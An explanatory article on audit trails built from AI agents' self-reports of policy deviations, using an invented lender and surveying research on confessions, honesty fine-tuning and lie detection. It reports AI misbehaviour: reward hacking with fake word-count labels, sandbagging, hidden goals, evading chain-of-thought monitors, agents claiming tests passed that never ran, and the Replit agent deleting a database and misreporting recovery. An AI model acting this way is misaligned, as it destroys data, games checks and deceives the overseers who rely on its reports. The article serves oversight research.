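# Audit trails built from AI systems' reports of their own policy deviations

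## What is an audit trail of AI self-assessments, and who would use it?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone who was not present work out what happened and check it. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an *audit trail* must contain enough information for a reader to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from start to result. An *audit log* only has to be a chronological record of system activities.

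An audit trail of AI self-assessments includes an AI system's own statements about whether its work followed the rules. An organisation that uses such a system to make or prepare decisions about loans, treatment, jobs or benefits can ask it, for each decision, whether it followed its instructions, and can store the answers with the ordinary records. This organisation is called the *deployer*, as distinct from the provider that built the system.

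The *policy* is the deployer's written rules for the system, each with an identifier and a version. A *deviation* is an action or decision that breaks a rule of the policy in force at the time, whether or not harm follows. The surrounding software writes the *event log*, a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls (the model's requests to other software, for instance to open a file). The *self-report* is the model's statement about whether its work complied with the policy. The *audit trail* combines event logs and self-reports with versions, approvals and follow-up, in an order that a reviewer can retrace.

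*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a closely related definition. Its trail is chronological and tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them. It links technical facts, such as which model version was live, to human decisions, such as who approved that version and on what conditions. It can also include attestations, in which a named person states, for example, that a deployment complies with a policy. A self-report is rather like an attestation written by the model. But unlike a person who attests, a model has no job or reputation at stake, so readers can give its self-report weight only on the basis of its accuracy.

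### An invented lender

The lender in this example is an invention, and so are its figures. It uses an AI agent, a language model that can call tools and act over several steps, to decide 100,000 payment-relief requests a year. The requests come from borrowers who have trouble paying and want to postpone or lower their instalments. The policy has four rules:

1. Check the applicant's income against two documents.
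2. Refer any amount above €10,000 to a person.
3. Do not use health information.
4. Give the true main reason for a refusal.

One borrower asks to postpone €2,400 and uploads a payslip and a bank statement. The agent opens the payslip, finds that the income matches the form, and approves the request without opening the bank statement. This is a deviation because the agent has broken Rule 1, even though the income figure may well be correct and the borrower may deserve the relief.

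The event log for the request has about four lines: form received, payslip opened, decision written, letter sent. The self-report might read "Rule 1 not met: income checked against the payslip only" or "All four rules followed". The lender's software does not guarantee that the self-report is accurate.

### Who writes which record

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish the two records in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The software around an agent records each tool call as the agent makes it, while the agent itself writes the closing report. In the 5,851 real coding-agent sessions they studied, the report referred to about one action in eleven. Those reports were ordinary closing summaries, not answers to a question about rules, so the figure does not carry over to a lender that asks about four rules by number. It is still a good reason not to substitute the self-report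 for the log.

A self-report, strictly speaking, is narrower than a summary. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) uses "confession" for a second output, separate from the main answer, in which the model reports how well it complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions or policies. OpenAI trained a model to produce these reports and calls the work a proof of concept.

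The event log is independent of the model, but not of the deployer's own software. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark of the records agents leave behind, covered sixteen frameworks for running agents, and in every one the software that drives the agent was the record's only writer. Readers of such records could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. The lender could rely less on that software by keeping a second record from a separate system, such as its document store, if that store lists every file it serves.

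### What the log leaves open

If an accurate log shows that the agent opened a payslip, a reader judging whether this was a deviation still needs the text of Rule 1 as it stood that day and some assurance that the log would have shown a second document if the agent had opened one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same gap in agents that send messages, where a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which organisational policy permitted it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the gap to how agents run. The log keeps the effects of an action, but the system discards the prompts and working context containing the grounds for it once the task is over. According to *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), commercial tracing tools do not close the gap either, because they record which agent called which tool but do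 not test whether those records are enough to judge a particular decision.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this point precisely. Checking a rule against a record can give one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable. If even one field the check requires is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, the result is undecidable, however many events the log contains. If the lender's log records "document opened" twice without naming the document, the agent may have opened two documents, or the payslip twice. Rule 1 is then undecidable for this request and for every other request with only those two lines in the log.

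The lender can fix that fault by adding a field, but Rules 3 and 4 are harder to check. If the borrower's file contains a note about a hospital stay, the log can show that the agent read the note, but not whether it affected the decision. For a refusal, the log contains the reason the agent gave, which may not be the true one. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), record fields cannot determine whether an agent followed a rule about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

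The log also seldom shows whether the model detected a conflict. An agent that overlooked Rule 1 and an agent that treated the payslip as good enough can produce identical log entries. The lender would want to know which happened, because a more prominent instruction might fix the oversight, while accepting the payslip might call for stricter wording. A self-report can provide an answer, though that answer is generated text and could be wrong.

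The lender may not need the model's own account, because a second model could read the log instead. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 900 stored agent runs. One model turned each run into a short factual ledger without seeing any rule, and another model later checked rules against the ledger alone. The checking model was significantly more accurate with the ledger than with the full run on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. A deployer could therefore check last year's decisions against a rule it wrote yesterday without using any self-reports.

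Checking Rules 1 and 2 may not even require a second model. A short program can count the documents and compare the amount with €10,000, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that extraction by fixed rules did better than ledgers on some rules about single actions. Their ledgers did poorly on rules that require judging what a message contains, and Rule 4 is similar. The case for self-reports is therefore strongest for rules that can't be checked from the log. Wrong self-reports are also hardest to catch on those rules, and better logging does not remove that difficulty.

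### Four possible outcomes

An agent either complies with a given rule on a given request or deviates from it, and it either mentions a deviation in its self-report or does not. OpenAI sorts its confession results the same way.

| | Self-report mentions a deviation | Self-report mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complied** | False report | Correct clean entry |
| **Agent deviated** | Reported deviation | Missed deviation |

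A *clean entry* is a self-report that states no deviation. A *false report* is a self-report of a deviation that did not occur, and a *missed deviation* is one that the self-report does not mention. The payslip request belongs in the bottom row, and its column depends on what the model states.

Someone who reads only the self-reports can't tell whether the agent followed the rules. A clean entry for the payslip request looks the same as one for a request where the agent opened both documents. To tell them apart, the reader needs the event log or a fresh check of the case, which takes seconds for Rule 1 but may not be possible for Rule 3.

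The table applies to each rule separately. If the agent refuses a request, admits that it gave a misleading reason, and does not mention that it checked only one document, it has reported one deviation and missed another. Sometimes the correct row is open to dispute. For example, the policy may not say whether two payslips from consecutive months count as two documents. Until the lender clarifies the policy, nobody can say whether an entry that reports no deviation is correct.

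### Who reads the trail

The lender's internal risk team wants to find problems and fix them. Ojewale and colleagues describe a comparable case at a hypothetical bank, where a customer follows a chatbot's mortgage guidance and then learns from the underwriters that the product does not suit the customer's income. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version was in use, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. In many deployments, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An audit trail puts it in one sequence, though Ojewale and colleagues warn that a sequence shows the order of events, not their causes.

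Self-reports would let the team start investigating before a complaint arrives. If reported deviations from Rule 1 double in the week after a prompt change, the team knows which rule and which change to look at. The team can tolerate a fair number of false reports, since each takes only some review time. Missed deviations are worse because they never come up for review. Self-reports alone can't settle some questions. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system investigates delayed follow-up care and needs to know how often clinicians accepted an assistant's draft notes with hardly any edits. This concerns the staff as much as the model, and the trail will include the information only if someone recorded the edits.

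An external auditor must form an independent opinion without relying on the word of the risk team or the model. Drawing on established assurance practice, Zhao asks for four things to be specified before the auditor reads any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each, and the decision rule. The claim "Our agent checks income properly" doesn't meet these requirements, but "Every request that the agent decided in March met Rule 1, version 2" could, if the event log and the document store's access list were named as the records and the rule for reading them were agreed.

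One authenticated exception is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every request in scope and that each one conforms. Anything in between is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In the lender's case, a self-report admitting the single-document check would contradict the March claim if the log and the access list confirmed it, but a month of clean entries would not establish the claim. The auditor also depends on choices the lender made long before the audit, because no auditor can restore a field that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditing, the process of reconstructing and judging behaviour, from auditability, the property of a system that makes that process possible.

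A regulator supervises many firms, investigates particular ones and can enforce the law against them. It needs records that still exist when a complaint surfaces months later, and that show who authorised what. Legal duties to keep logs are coming, including Article 12 of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, though Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The regulator also has to examine the policy itself, which the other readers may take as given, because the four rules are the lender's own. If the law required a stricter income check than Rule 1 does, the agent could follow the policy in all 100,000 decisions and report on each one accurately, and the lender would still be breaking the law.

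These readers should not all have the same access to the trail. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose private records to developers and auditors who don't need them, and proposes drawing limited views from one common record, each for a stated purpose. Under the lender's Rule 3, for example, if the trail stores whole files to show that the agent ignored health information, everyone with access to the trail can read about the hospital stay. An analyst counting the agent's admissions under Rule 1 needs the rule number, policy version and date, but not borrowers' names.

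## How can a model be made to report its own deviations?

An analyst can count the agent's admissions under Rule 1 only if the agent makes them, and it often won't if nobody asks. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by agents in realistic work settings, some models claimed compliance in their final reports right after a violation. The lender therefore has to ask, either by questioning its existing model or by using one trained to answer such questions accurately.

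### Asking after the task

The easiest method is to ask a follow-up question. After the agent approves the €2,400 request, the lender's software sends one more message asking whether the agent followed the policy, and stores the reply.

Testing a question of this kind requires false answers that the model can recognise as false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found such answers in two Chinese models of the Qwen3 family, whose training makes them censor certain political topics. The models often answered falsely on these topics but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the knowledge. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether the answer contained inaccurate or biased statements. The question worked on the larger model but also led to more false admissions. The smaller model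 admitted fault more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its admissions were misleading.

Models gave much better verdicts when they saw their own answers presented as another model's. These verdicts came close to those of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that served as the upper bound. The lender could copy this by pasting the record of a request into a fresh session and asking whether the agent in the record followed the four rules. But the fresh session would contain only what was recorded, while the original conversation still holds everything the agent read.

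The wording of the question matters too. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used fine-tuning (further training on examples) to teach a model to avoid certain ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for stating its constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to its own behaviour, since its verbal self-reports were more accurate than a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity), but it could no longer list the rules when asked. If the result carries over, the lender should print the four rules in the question and ask about each by number, even if the provider has trained the model on them.

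### Confessions: a second output with its own reward

Asking a better question can't remove a habit that the model learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually mixes correctness with helpfulness, style and safety. If a flawed answer that looks finished scores higher than one that admits the flaw, the model learns not to admit flaws.

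The confessions method, which OpenAI described in December 2025, has the model admit deviations in a separate report after it answers. A system message (an instruction from the operator's software, not from the user) prompts the report. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or hard judgement calls. For the payslip request, a good report would list the four rules, mark Rule 1 as not met because the agent never opened the bank statement, and perhaps add that the policy doesn't specify whether a payslip alone is enough for small amounts.

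A separate reward model scores this report for the completeness of its list, the accuracy of its analysis and its coverage of uncertainties. During training, that score affects only the report, and the report never changes the reward for the main answer. If the agent gives a misleading reason for a refusal and the main grader accepts it, the agent keeps the reward for its answer whatever it reports afterwards, and earns another by admitting that the reason was misleading. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds.

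A model that can fool the main grader might also fool the confession grader, but OpenAI argues that telling the truth is usually the easier way to score well. Barak and colleagues describe a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. Training then favours the cheat. In the report, though, the model can point to the cheat, and a grader can check one specific admission far more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If a false report would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.

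Training rewards honesty when the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. This condition is easy to meet for Rule 1, because the grader can look for a second document in the transcript. It is harder to meet for Rule 3. If a hospital note influenced a refusal and left no trace, the grader might accept a false denial 99.9% of the time but accept a true, complicated admission only 95% of the time, because it misreads the rest. Training would then reward the denial. A model that does not know how closely the grader will look may still do better to admit everything, and honesty learned on easy cases may carry over to hard ones. But the incentive to be honest is weakest on the rules for which the lender has no other evidence.

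OpenAI tested the more tractable part of this argument by deliberately training a model against a weak grader. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of roughly the right length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, and the grader accepted them. As training went on, the model got better at this trick and the grader judged its answers less accurately.

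The same weak grader also scored the confessions, which became more accurate. By the end of training, the model admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. In the letter example, its report marked the word-count instruction as not met, despite the labels. This is good evidence that a grader too weak to find a fault can still reward the model for disclosing it. However, word counts are an easy case because anyone can confirm the admission by counting.

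The method also needs no labels showing whether the model really complied. A developer who had such labels could penalise the deviation directly. The reports stayed accurate even when the model answered without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many models write before answering. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining misses to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its own mistake. Barak and colleagues also concede that the report's fixed structure limits it, since a model may honestly answer the questions it was given and still not mention a problem outside them. If the lender has forgotten to write a rule against rounding incomes upwards, a report on Rules 1 to 4 may omit the rounding.

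### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce confessions and tried it on several sets of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model failed to comply and did not say so in 4.4% of all test cases, which OpenAI calls the probability of a false negative. The denominator includes cases in which the model complied, so the share of deviations that went unreported was higher.

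The share of deviations that went unreported depends on how often the model deviated. If it failed to comply in 20% of cases, 4.4 out of every 20 deviations went unreported, or 22%. The unreported share would be 44% at a non-compliance rate of 10%, and just under 9% at a rate of 50%. These conversions are rough because the 4.4% is an average over test sets that may have had different non-compliance rates.

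The lender example shows how this kind of figure can make self-reports look better than they are when deviations are rare. Suppose the agent breaks at least one rule on 2,000 of its 100,000 requests. The self-reports mention 1,600 of these deviations, but they also falsely report deviations on 980 (1%) of the compliant requests.

| | Self-report mentions a deviation | Self-report mentions none |
|---|---|---|
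| **Agent complied (98,000)** | 980 | 97,020 |
| **Agent deviated (2,000)** | 1,600 | 400 |

Calculated in OpenAI's way, the false-negative figure is 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%. Yet the self-reports missed a fifth of the deviations.

Two other measures keep these things apart. *Recall* is the share of real deviations that the self-reports mention: 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of reported deviations that are real: 1,600 out of 2,580, or 62%. A model could reach perfect recall by reporting a deviation every time, and its precision would then be only 2%. Researchers often combine the two in the *F1 score*:

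F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the lender this gives 2 × 0.62 × 0.80 / 1.42, or about 0.70. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. It weights the two equally, which the lender might not want if a missed deviation is much worse than a wasted review.

### Learning from small admissions

OpenAI's method needs reinforcement learning and a second reward model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a much simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, to make 770 short training conversations. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the previous answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make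 some mistakes as well as to admit them.

The researchers then tested whether this habit carried over to hidden goals, a far more serious matter. In four simulated tasks, each lasting between 20 and 150 turns, they gave the model an ordinary goal and a second one that the user would not have wanted, and told it to keep the second one secret. For comparison, the model also did the tasks without a hidden goal. Afterwards, the researchers asked it whether it had one.

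The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal, for an F1 score of 0. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.98, and the model wrongly claimed to have a hidden goal in at most 1% of control cases. The researchers split each hidden goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten repeated interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the result held even when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story.

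This is a striking amount of transfer from admitting mistakes in school questions. Still, F1 would be lower at the lender, even if the model were just as accurate, because deviations are rarer there. Li and colleagues ran equal numbers of conversations with and without a hidden goal, whereas only 2% of the lender's requests involve a deviation. With equal groups and a false-report rate of 1%, an F1 of 0.98 implies a recall of about 97%. At the lender, those same rates would produce 1,940 true admissions and 980 false ones per 100,000 requests. About a third of all reported deviations would be wrong, and F1 would fall to 0.79.

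The experiment also measures whether a model discloses what someone told it to do, while the lender wants to know what the agent did. The researchers scored an admission as correct if the prompt contained a hidden goal, whether or not the model had achieved it, and success rates at achieving the goal ranged from 45% to 100%. The starting score of 0 is also specific to this setting, since GPT-4.1 had been told to keep quiet and a lender's agent normally isn't.

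In follow-up experiments, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, putting the wrong answers into the conversation without teaching the model to produce them. Most of the benefit disappeared, so it seems that the model has to learn to admit errors of its own making. Another version used very hard questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Training it to give truthful verdicts on those answers did little, but training it to give verdicts that matched its mistaken beliefs restored much of the effect.

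This second finding limits what any self-report can reveal. The training makes a model more likely to state what it believes about its own work. If the lender's agent believes that payslips from two consecutive months count as two documents, it will candidly report that it complied with Rule 1.

The model also disclosed more when multiple-choice questions came before open ones than when all the questions were open, perhaps because it stayed consistent with its first honest answer. Asking about harm worked less well than asking about hidden goals or compliance. A lender would probably learn more by starting with "Which of these statements about Rule 1 is true?" than with "Did you do anything wrong?"

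Because Li and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, a deployer could in principle repeat the procedure. However, the training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow system instructions. When these conflicted with a user's request, the model followed them 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. An agent that reports its deviations better but follows the lender's policy less reliably may not be an improvement. The drop also makes the main result harder to interpret, since a model that obeys system instructions less will be worse at keeping a secret those instructions told it to keep. Li and colleagues think this contributes to the effect but is unlikely to be the main cause.

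The lender could avoid the side effect by leaving the working agent unchanged and giving its transcripts to a fine-tuned copy. When Li and colleagues tested this arrangement, detection was slightly worse, recovery of details dropped more, and cover stories now worked on the copy in all four tasks. The copy still did far better than the untrained model.

### Anthropic's comparison of techniques

Each of these experiments tested one method on its own material. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared many methods. They used five settings in which a model says things it has reason to know are false. In two of them, the released Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied under pressure from the prompt. In the other three, researchers had trained a Claude model to lie or to conceal something, such as a secret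 instruction or a hidden goal. No technique could use labelled examples from these settings, because an auditor who already knew the right answers would have little need for the model's account.

The researchers tested the models in settings chosen because models lie in them. Without any intervention, the models were honest in 27% of cases on average. Fine-tuning them on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%. The training data consisted of confessions of harmful instructions and confessions of earlier lies, and did not cover the test settings. Also adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised the average to 65%, the best result in the study.

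Results varied widely around the average. The best combination reached roughly 80% or more in three of the five settings. It did worst with the model that had a hidden goal, where fine-tuning achieved 36% and prompting alone 10%. That setting is the closest to asking an agent about its own motives, as Rule 3 requires, and the one where the researchers were least sure how much the model knows about itself.

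Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether a given statement was false. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5. The untreated model scored 0.82 when asked to classify its own statements, and the best combination of fine-tuning and prompting scored 0.88. As in the experiments with the Qwen3 models, quoting the transcript to the model worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. Training a model to tell a particular lie evidently does not stop it from recognising the lie when the text appears in another context.

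On ordinary user queries, most of these classifiers flagged around 5% of answers. Some of the flags were correct, because the answers contained errors. But at the same rate, the lender would have 5,000 requests a year to review, more than twice the number of deviations in the example.

The researchers tried to train a separate "honest-only" mode, marked by special tags, in the hope that it would share the model's knowledge without its tendency to lie. This worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general. Models still sometimes lied inside the tags, and training the honest mode also changed their ordinary answers. OpenAI's confession method relies on a similar separation between answer and report. Its training was different, so it may not fail in the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume the separation will hold.

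### More honest, or only more thorough?

Sam Marks, who worked on the Anthropic comparison, took up this doubt in a public exchange with two of the OpenAI researchers, Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu. Marks questioned whether the improvement in the reports, which nobody disputed, had anything to do with honesty.

Marks starts from the other experiments, which suggest that honesty training helps only in situations where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. OpenAI's training environments did not specifically push the model to lie in its reports, and GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well before any confession training, as Barak agreed. OpenAI's analysis of errors found no case in which the trained model had deliberately left something out, but according to Wu, the untrained model had no such cases either. Marks concluded that the training had probably made the model more complete and more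 competent at writing reports, which is useful but different from making it more honest.

Marks at first suspected that the model was only learning what the grader liked. Wu and Barak answered that the tests used a different judge from the one in training and asked it a different question, whether the report described the specific misbehaviour the test was designed to provoke. Marks dropped the point, but Wu conceded a weaker version of it. The training grader seemed to prefer longer reports, and a longer report has more sentences that a judge might read as an admission. If that were happening, admissions should also rise in cases where the model had done nothing wrong, and they did rise slightly on some tests.

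Wu's best counter-evidence was the experiment with the weak grader. The model picked up the trick in its main answer without anyone setting out to train dishonest answers, as could happen in ordinary training, yet its reports became more accurate. Marks replied that this shows little without a comparison run in which the model learns the same trick but gets no confession training. He expected the reports' accuracy to hold steady or even improve in such a run. Barak expected it to stay flat, and Wu expected the reports to be significantly less accurate than with the training. OpenAI had not done the run, so this part of the disagreement was unresolved.

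Barak and colleagues later published a more detailed comparison of reports before and after training, using a newer version of the method. A judge sorted each report into one of five categories, which ranged from linking the misbehaviour to a failed instruction, through being unsure whether it had happened, to denying it outright. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the main effect was that fewer reports were unsure and more named the failed instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a threshold in its instructions.

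One would expect a more thorough reporter to shift from "unsure" to "failed", and the sandbagging cases suggest that facts are easier to obtain than motives. Marks's reading seems to fit this evidence somewhat better, though, as Wu pointed out, it is hard to tell a model that tries harder to find the truth from one that is more honest. The lender need not care about the difference when the agent has overlooked a bank statement, since Rule 1 requires only thoroughness. The difference matters if the agent ever has a reason to hide something, because none of OpenAI's tests seems to have put the model under much pressure to lie in the report itself.

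### How far use has gone

Almost at once, eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* suggested that confessions could provide audit trails for regulators, internal risk teams and external auditors. The article did not report any organisation using them this way.

OpenAI's proof of concept used relatively little computation and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that the method could run across all of the company's production training because it needs no special labelled data, and that they looked forward to testing it at a larger scale. No 2026 system card or product is known to use such reports. Anthropic may be closer to using the broader technique routinely, since Wang and colleagues say their honesty fine-tuning resembles existing practice at the company. However, this is training for honesty in general and doesn't produce a report for each decision.

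In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought when testers instructed them to, and stressed the need for auditing techniques that look beyond it. Confessions are an obvious candidate but have not yet proved to be a replacement. Barak and colleagues gave monitoring software a model's confession, either alongside its reasoning text or in place of it. The monitor did better in some tests, but in many it did worse with confessions than with the reasoning text. They note that several of those tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias, which a report on compliance with instructions is not meant to capture.

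For now, a deployer that wants self-reports will probably have to prompt for them. The lender can send its four rules with the question, ask about each one separately and compare the answers with those from a fresh session. It would have to measure the reports' recall and precision on its own requests, since none of the published figures comes from decisions like these.

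## What do self-reports leave out or get wrong?

The lender would learn from recall and precision how many of its self-reports are wrong, but not why. Suppose the self-report for the payslip request lists no deviation. The agent may have overlooked the bank statement, or read Rule 1 as requiring only one document. It may even have mentioned the missing check in its working text but left it out of the self-report. An entry that does admit a deviation can still be too vague to act on, and in some of the lender's 980 false reports, the agent may say it didn't open a second document when it did.

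The remedy for an omission or error in a self-report depends on its cause, and clearer wording won't stop an agent from concealing a deviation. Here, an agent "noticed" a deviation if its reasoning text or other answers show that it had the relevant facts. This definition doesn't imply anything about whether the agent is conscious.

### The agent did not notice

Some of the clearest examples come from the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in its closing report, but it never ran the tests. Its log for that work contained twelve actions, and the only commands were text searches over the test files. Another agent reported creating a numbered pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log showed only commands for inspecting an earlier test run and some files.

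Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may well have believed they had reached the state they described. At the lender, an agent might list the two files in a borrower's folder, open one, and report that two documents confirm the borrower's income.

An agent's own plan may be one source of such errors. Many coding agents write down what they intend to do, so the researchers could compare the plan, the log and the report. They sorted the steps in each into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far the work departed from the plan:

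divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of planned steps

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order. A second index shows whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / number of reported steps

Suppose the lender's agent plans to open the payslip, open the bank statement and decide. It skips the bank statement but reports all three steps. If each step counts as its own type, divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, and repair is (3 − 2)/3, also 0.33. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than the agent's actions were.

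When the work departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, repair rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports did not drift in general, as the median repair value was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value.

The formulas produce part of this rise. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair can't be above zero. More divergence leaves more room for positive values but doesn't force them, so the positive values at high divergence are still evidence of drift. The data don't show why the drift happens. For the lender, a report that matches the prescribed procedure step by step is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

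An unverified claim also caused trouble in live use in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's production database during a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and the breach of his instructions, but told him that rolling the database back would not work. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

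The agent correctly reported that it had deviated from policy, but it misreported the damage. If Lemkin had trusted the rest of the report because the admission was true, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

### Habits and causes the agent can't observe

The Replit agent also wrote that it had panicked. A log can confirm a deletion, but not that kind of explanation. Several 2026 studies tested how well models can describe their own habits and the influences on their answers.

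*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models showed particular behaviors under different conditions, then asked the models to predict those rates. One of its nine evaluations measured how often a model dropped a correct exam answer when the user pushed back, with a separate rate for each subject. The study tested nine base models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

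When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so asking them about themselves brought no detectable benefit. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions, gave a correlation of 0.53.

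Asking the lender's agent how often it skips the second document is therefore a poor question. Asking whether it opened the bank statement may still be a good one, because the answer is in the conversation, and Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of behaviour, not reports on finished work.

Rule 3 is harder because knowing whether a hospital note influenced a refusal requires knowing whether the decision would have been different without it. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions of this kind and checked the answers by running both versions of the prompt. On one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, 623, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change it. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

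Raw accuracy is misleading on such questions. If an edit changes the answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. Likewise, a lender's agent that always produced a clean entry would be right on 98,000 of 100,000 requests. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best fixed guess from each model's score and call the remainder skill. The best of 18 models averaged 0.147 on a scale that nominally runs from −1 to 1.

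That figure is less bad than it looks, because the highest possible skill is 1 minus the score of the fixed guess. At the lender, that maximum would be only 0.02. The models do have some information about their own behaviour, though it may not be exclusive to them. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to explain behaviour, one model could sometimes explain another's answers better than the model that gave them.

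Models report their own accuracy much better when someone gives them the figures. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models how accurately they answered multiple-choice questions in up to 20 exam subjects. Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between its estimated and actual accuracy. When the researchers supplied the actual figures, all 18 models repeated them perfectly. When the models had to estimate from prior knowledge, their scores ranged from 0.316 to 0.904, and four scored worse than a guess of 50% for every subject would have. These tests concern competence rather than rule-breaking, but they are a good reason for the lender to count deviations from its records instead of asking the agent for an estimate.

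Asking an agent repeatedly would not help much either, because it may give the same wrong account every time. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model a questionnaire about its behaviour 30 times. The answers were very stable, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' actual behaviour was only 0.09.

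### The agent misread the rule

A borrower asks to postpone three instalments of €4,000 each, or €12,000 in total. Rule 2 requires the agent to refer any amount above €10,000 to a person. If the agent takes "amount" to mean a single instalment, it will decide the request itself and report that it followed Rule 2. Honesty training doesn't fix this error, because the agent believes its report. The lender would be more likely to spot the error if the entry also stated how the agent read "amount", for instance "Rule 2 followed: €4,000 per instalment".

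Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem defining "lie" in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They told an AI judge that any factually incorrect statement is a direct falsehood, but also that honest mistakes are not lies. If a model gave a wrong answer in good faith, the judge could justify either verdict. When GPT-5 reviewed the initial labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed.

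Models also failed to flag some behaviour that the researchers had classed as lying, including invented explanations of how a model had reached an answer and some cases of agreeing with a user's mistaken view. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their categories, which rest on human intuitions about deception, may not match anything the models represent. If so, a model can answer "no" to "Did you lie?" without concealing anything. Similarly, the agent might read the hospital note, mention it nowhere, and answer "no" to "Did you use health information?" because it doesn't count reading alone as use.

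Role instructions also complicate self-reports. In one scenario from Hopkins and colleagues, the model plays a company spokesperson whose manager wants to stress a packaging defect instead of possible contamination. They note that the model may hold different beliefs while it plays the role. A lender may get a milder version of this problem if it tells its agent to follow Rule 1 and also to settle small requests quickly, because the agent may treat the second instruction as an exception to the first.

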